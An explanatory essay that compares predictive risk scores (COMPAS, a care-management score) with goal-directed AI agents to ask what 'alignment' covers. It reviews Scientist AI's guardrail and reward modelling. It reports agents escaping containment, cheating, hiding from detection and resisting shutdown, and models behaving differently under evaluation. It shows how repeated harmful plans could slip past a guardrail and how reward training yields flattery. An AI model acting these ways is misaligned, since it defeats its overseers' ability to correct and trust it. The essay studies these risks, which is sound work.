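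Two books give longer versions of the wide view. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) discusses COMPAS alongside research on agents that learn from rewards. LaCroix (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, treats bias, fairness and opacity as instances of one problem. According to a review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he wants to separate that problem from superintelligence and connect it to harms that AI already causes.

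LaCroix borrows a model from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent who may have different aims or know different things. An agent in this sense need not be an AI that acts by itself. LaCroix's later paper, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), locates misalignment along three axes: objectives, information and principals. The care-management score has problems on all three. Its objective was cost instead of need, outsiders could rarely see how it worked, and hospitals, insurers and patients wanted different things from it. LaCroix would therefore ask whether the score is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

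### The case for a narrow definition

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He repeated the definition in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, and called the property "intent alignment". By this definition, an assistant that tries to book the right flight but misreads the date is incompetent rather than misaligned. A misaligned assistant might understand the request but pursue something else.

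Christiano's narrow definition limits alignment to the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. It excludes risk scores such as the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points without trying to keep a defendant in jail or achieve anything else. It also excludes the question of what people ought to want. Christiano did not insist on the word "alignment" for the problem he defined, but he thought it needed its own name.

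Gabriel and Ghazavi also give reasons to treat agents separately, although they use "alignment" broadly. They argue that intelligence combined with autonomy creates new challenges. An agent can find solutions that surprise its designers, and people can ask whether it has a lasting disposition such as compassion, a question that would make little sense for a simple tool. They also report the argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, an argument that does not apply to a predictor that is just a table of points.

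A wide definition can also obscure which remedy a problem needs. Obermeyer and colleagues, working with the developer, largely repaired the care-management score by changing its label, and they had no reason to fear that the score would undermine the change. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes a different kind of failure, in which agents in recent incidents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Changing a label would not be enough to stop that, and research on how to shut down a resisting agent would not help a hospital decide between predicting cost and illness.

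One reply is that once people use a score, it becomes part of something that acts. A hospital that enrols everyone above the 97th percentile is pursuing an objective, and the score supplies much of that objective. This is a good reason to examine the whole institution, as Osoba and colleagues recommend, but the same reasoning would include a thermometer, since people act on its readings. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite a well-known account of low bridges in New York that blocked buses travelling from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier public spaces. Those bridges served bad values, but if "misaligned" covered them too, the word would be of little use. A more workable limit is to include only systems that developers train to meet an objective, which would cover the care-management score but not the bridges.

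Another reply is that the boundary between predicting and acting isn't sharp. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Bengio and others set out one of the main proposals for safe prediction, describes agency as a matter of degree. However, a difference of degree can still be large enough to require different tests.

### A risk score and an agent

Suppose a hospital uses the care-management score and also asks an AI agent to reduce readmissions. The agent can read records, book appointments and write to patients.

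| | Care-management score | Agent reducing readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the objective comes from** | The developer's choice of label | The hospital's instruction, and tendencies the agent acquired in training |
| **Whether it can act to protect or extend the objective** | No, it only outputs numbers | Yes, through bookings, records and messages |
| **Who can correct it** | The developer or the hospital | The same people, unless the agent evades them |
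| **Whose values count** | Disputed between managers, insurers and patients | Disputed between the same people |

A risk score and an agent both depend on an objective that people chose, and both can meet it in an unwelcome way. An agent told to reduce readmissions could discourage sick patients from coming back. But an agent may also acquire aims that nobody wrote down. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests two sources of such aims: models trained on human writing may imitate human drives, and later training often rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them. A score can also learn a bad rule that nobody intended, such as linking cancer to marks on a scan, but it does not look for another way to apply that rule after engineers remove the marks.

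The clearest difference between predictive policing software and an agent that pursues a goal is the ability to protect an objective. The software can reinforce its own forecasts without anyone intending it, and police can stop this feedback loop by adjusting the data. The software has no way to respond to the adjustment, whereas an agent might find a way around it.

Correcting a score is technically easy, but institutions can make it hard. Obermeyer's team needed unusual access to find the fault in the care-management score, and the developer of COMPAS kept its method secret from the court in *Loomis*. Agents pose a further difficulty because a test may not show how they will behave later. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models changed their behaviour after detecting that researchers were evaluating them, or resisted being shut down. A risk score performs the same calculation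 in a test as in a courtroom, so if it works in the test but fails in the courtroom, the people or the circumstances must differ.

The question of whose values count is much the same for predictors as for AI alignment. Osoba and colleagues criticise the common assumption that each application has one correct value that only needs to be discovered. Even if it did, the people affected might not agree on it. Osoba and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on how to manage compromise.

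The comparison supports including prediction models in alignment, as long as people specify which problem they mean. The terms "intent alignment" and "social value alignment" already mark most of the distinction. A score used in court can be badly misaligned with social values, but a laboratory could fix every such score and still learn little about whether its agents conceal what they are doing.

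### Building an AI that only predicts

If the worst dangers come from goals, one solution is to build an AI that has none. LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal that Bengio founded, is developing such a system, called Scientist AI. In September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026).

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues analyse agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Their design centres on the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach as a bet that developers can direct growing capability into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency.

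The designers plan to separate facts from claims in the training data. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data record that the website made this claim. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, using everything else it has learned. The designers want it to learn about people's goals and deceptions without imitating them.

They also require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people see its output. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the match to be right. The requirement also forbids developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after deployment, which would rule out the hospital's mistake of keeping the more accurate of two models even though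 all of that model's patients died. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its answers when someone asks about them.

Before the system releases an answer, the software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, uses the Predictor to assess whether releasing it would cause harm. If the risk is too high, the scaffold returns "noprediction". The same check could control an agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the system compares the predicted consequences with safety thresholds before allowing it.

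Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error, before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The authors expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences.

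The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in those two assumptions. According to the paper, neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice, and experiments could show that R is too large but not that it is small. The illustration also assumes independence, which the theorem does not, and mistakes with a common cause would be much more likely to occur together. The bound gives researchers something definite to investigate, but it doesn't yet show that a working system would be safe.

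### The value choices that remain

Even if a Predictor had no goals, people would still have to make most of the choices that arise for a risk score. Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Predictor, call the definition of a harmful event "a normative decision" that humans should make. They say that finding a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is acceptable in their design because training does not push the Predictor towards or away from the event. The definition affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

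The guardrail treats harm as an event that either happens or does not, so someone has to set a threshold. For the mental-health chatbot, the event is severe harm to some minimum number of initially healthy users. If a designer sets that number at 1,000, a reply that would severely harm 900 does not count as harmful.

Designers also choose how much added risk is acceptable. The guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it does not. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least α, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering would cause harm. The table assumes a 1% chance of harm without the answer and adds two invented cases.

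| Chance of harm without the answer | Chance with the answer | Increase in percentage points | Increase in log-odds | Result if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 2.30 | Withhold |
| 1% | 30% | 29 | 3.75 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.41 | Release |

The guardrail blocks the first answer but releases the last, which adds about 110 times as much risk. A designer who wanted to minimise the expected number of harmful events would block the last answer before the first. Log-odds may suit catastrophes, which people want to keep extremely unlikely, but using them is a judgement about which risks deserve the most attention.

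The threshold rule for a doctor or judge weighs the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of failing to act. This guardrail counts the harm of withholding an answer only if that harm is part of the event the designers specified. If they specified mass poisoning, the guardrail would not count a patient who died because a nurse could not get an answer about an antidote. Bengio and colleagues state that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that settings where it is not need a separate analysis. Those settings include many hospital decisions. Using a single α for every question would also have the same problem as using a single medical threshold, because some answers are worth much more than others.

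The choice of what to predict changes more, because a user can ask about any statement. A hospital would not be stuck with a developer's decision to predict cost. The Predictor could also treat an arrest record as evidence about whether someone committed a crime, rather than as the outcome to predict, which is an advantage over the Public Safety Assessment. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could not determine from arrest data alone how neighbourhood affects offending. If the Predictor's other data did not settle the question either, its answer would depend on its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing evidence. Its designers want a neutral prior that favours simple explanations, but simplicity is no guide to how police in a particular city behave.

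A hospital that asked the Predictor about "need" would still have to decide whether need means how ill a patient is or how much the patient would benefit from treatment. Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor can consider several interpretations of a question, and that it has no guarantee of reaching moral truth.

Training also still involves some weighting of errors. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained with log loss has no goal, whereas one that gives a class double weight "does have a preference". They are right that the two differ, because extra weight on one class distorts the estimates, as it did in the bank's loan model. But log loss also weights errors at some thresholds more than others, which matters whenever a model is imperfect.

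Bengio and colleagues also require training to give enough weight to questions about safety. This doesn't change the correct answers, but it gives accuracy on these questions a higher priority because somebody judged that mistakes about them would be worse. That is a sensible use of values within the predictor's training.

When several predictions would each make themselves true, the scaffold may choose the one with the lower risk of harm. In the hospital example, with its 25% threshold, predictions of 0% and 30% survival are both self-fulfilling. If the designers had counted avoidable deaths as harm, the scaffold could choose 30%, and the patients would get treatment. The designers require explicit, audited criteria for such choices, which is better than letting retraining determine them by accident.

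The safety argument does not cover the failures of risk scores that worry people most. LawZero limits the argument to the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, and excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes. An accurate answer to a badly chosen question also falls outside that scope, because it involves no hidden goal. The care-management score forecast spending accurately, so a Predictor that did the same would be working as intended. LawZero accepts that the Predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle but does not care about the principle. It considers this an advantage, because the incentives that make the Predictor accurate then work together with those that make it safe.

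To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do. Read literally, this would stop a judge from asking whether a defendant will commit a crime, which is a typical use of risk scores.

### Reward models

Some predictors supply the goals of other systems. In Gabriel and Ghazavi's description, reward modelling gives an agent a learned reward function that people help to train. A common method shows raters two answers and asks which is better. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that

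probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reward model is an ordinary prediction model whose label is a person's choice. Developers must decide whom to ask and how to word the question, and Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments show how much the wording can matter. The reward model does not act, but engineers then train a second system to produce answers that score highly, which makes the prediction that system's objective.

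If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one, a perfectly calibrated reward model scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An assistant trained only to maximise the score would always flatter. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving away from the assistant's earlier behaviour. In the standard version, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so an assistant that used to flatter half the time would do so 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the plain answer.

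The reward model was accurate, and the assistant learned what engineers trained it to do. The problem was using a prediction of people's opinions as a goal, which is a choice about values. Reward models help determine what an agent tries to do, so anyone who accepts Christiano's definition has reason to study them. This is a stronger argument for including some predictors in alignment than the comparison between risk scores and agents.

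Scientist AI's designers avoid this problem in the Predictor by not rewarding it for pleasing anyone. The problem could return if someone used the Predictor to control a separate agent, which their paper allows. If the guardrail missed 1% of harmful plans and its mistakes were independent, an agent that submitted 100 different harmful plans would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. A low error rate on a random sample of plans therefore doesn't show that the guardrail is safe against an agent that can keep trying. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions and the safety of such agents to future work.

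### Language models that score people and act

A company might ask a language model to rate job applicants and then let it write to them and arrange interviews. The rating is a prediction, or at least looks like one, but writing to applicants and arranging interviews are actions. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to match human text has no goals as a predictor, but can easily acquire them through further training or from the software around it.

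That history makes its ratings different from those of the Public Safety Assessment. Someone who adds up a defendant's points gets the same total whatever the judge hopes to see. A chat model that has learned to please might rate an applicant more highly after a recruiter says she liked him. A test that compares the model's error rates by race or sex could miss this if it uses questions that don't reveal the user's opinion.

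Once the model also arranges the interviews, it influences the records that people use to judge its ratings. The company never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. This is true of a simple hiring score too, but a model with email access can also decide whom to encourage and what to tell the recruiter about the rest. The company would need to check the ratings against a measure of good work that it is prepared to defend, as it would for any prediction model. It would also need to restrict what the model can do and read the messages it sends, because accurate ratings would not show that the model had treated the applicants honestly.
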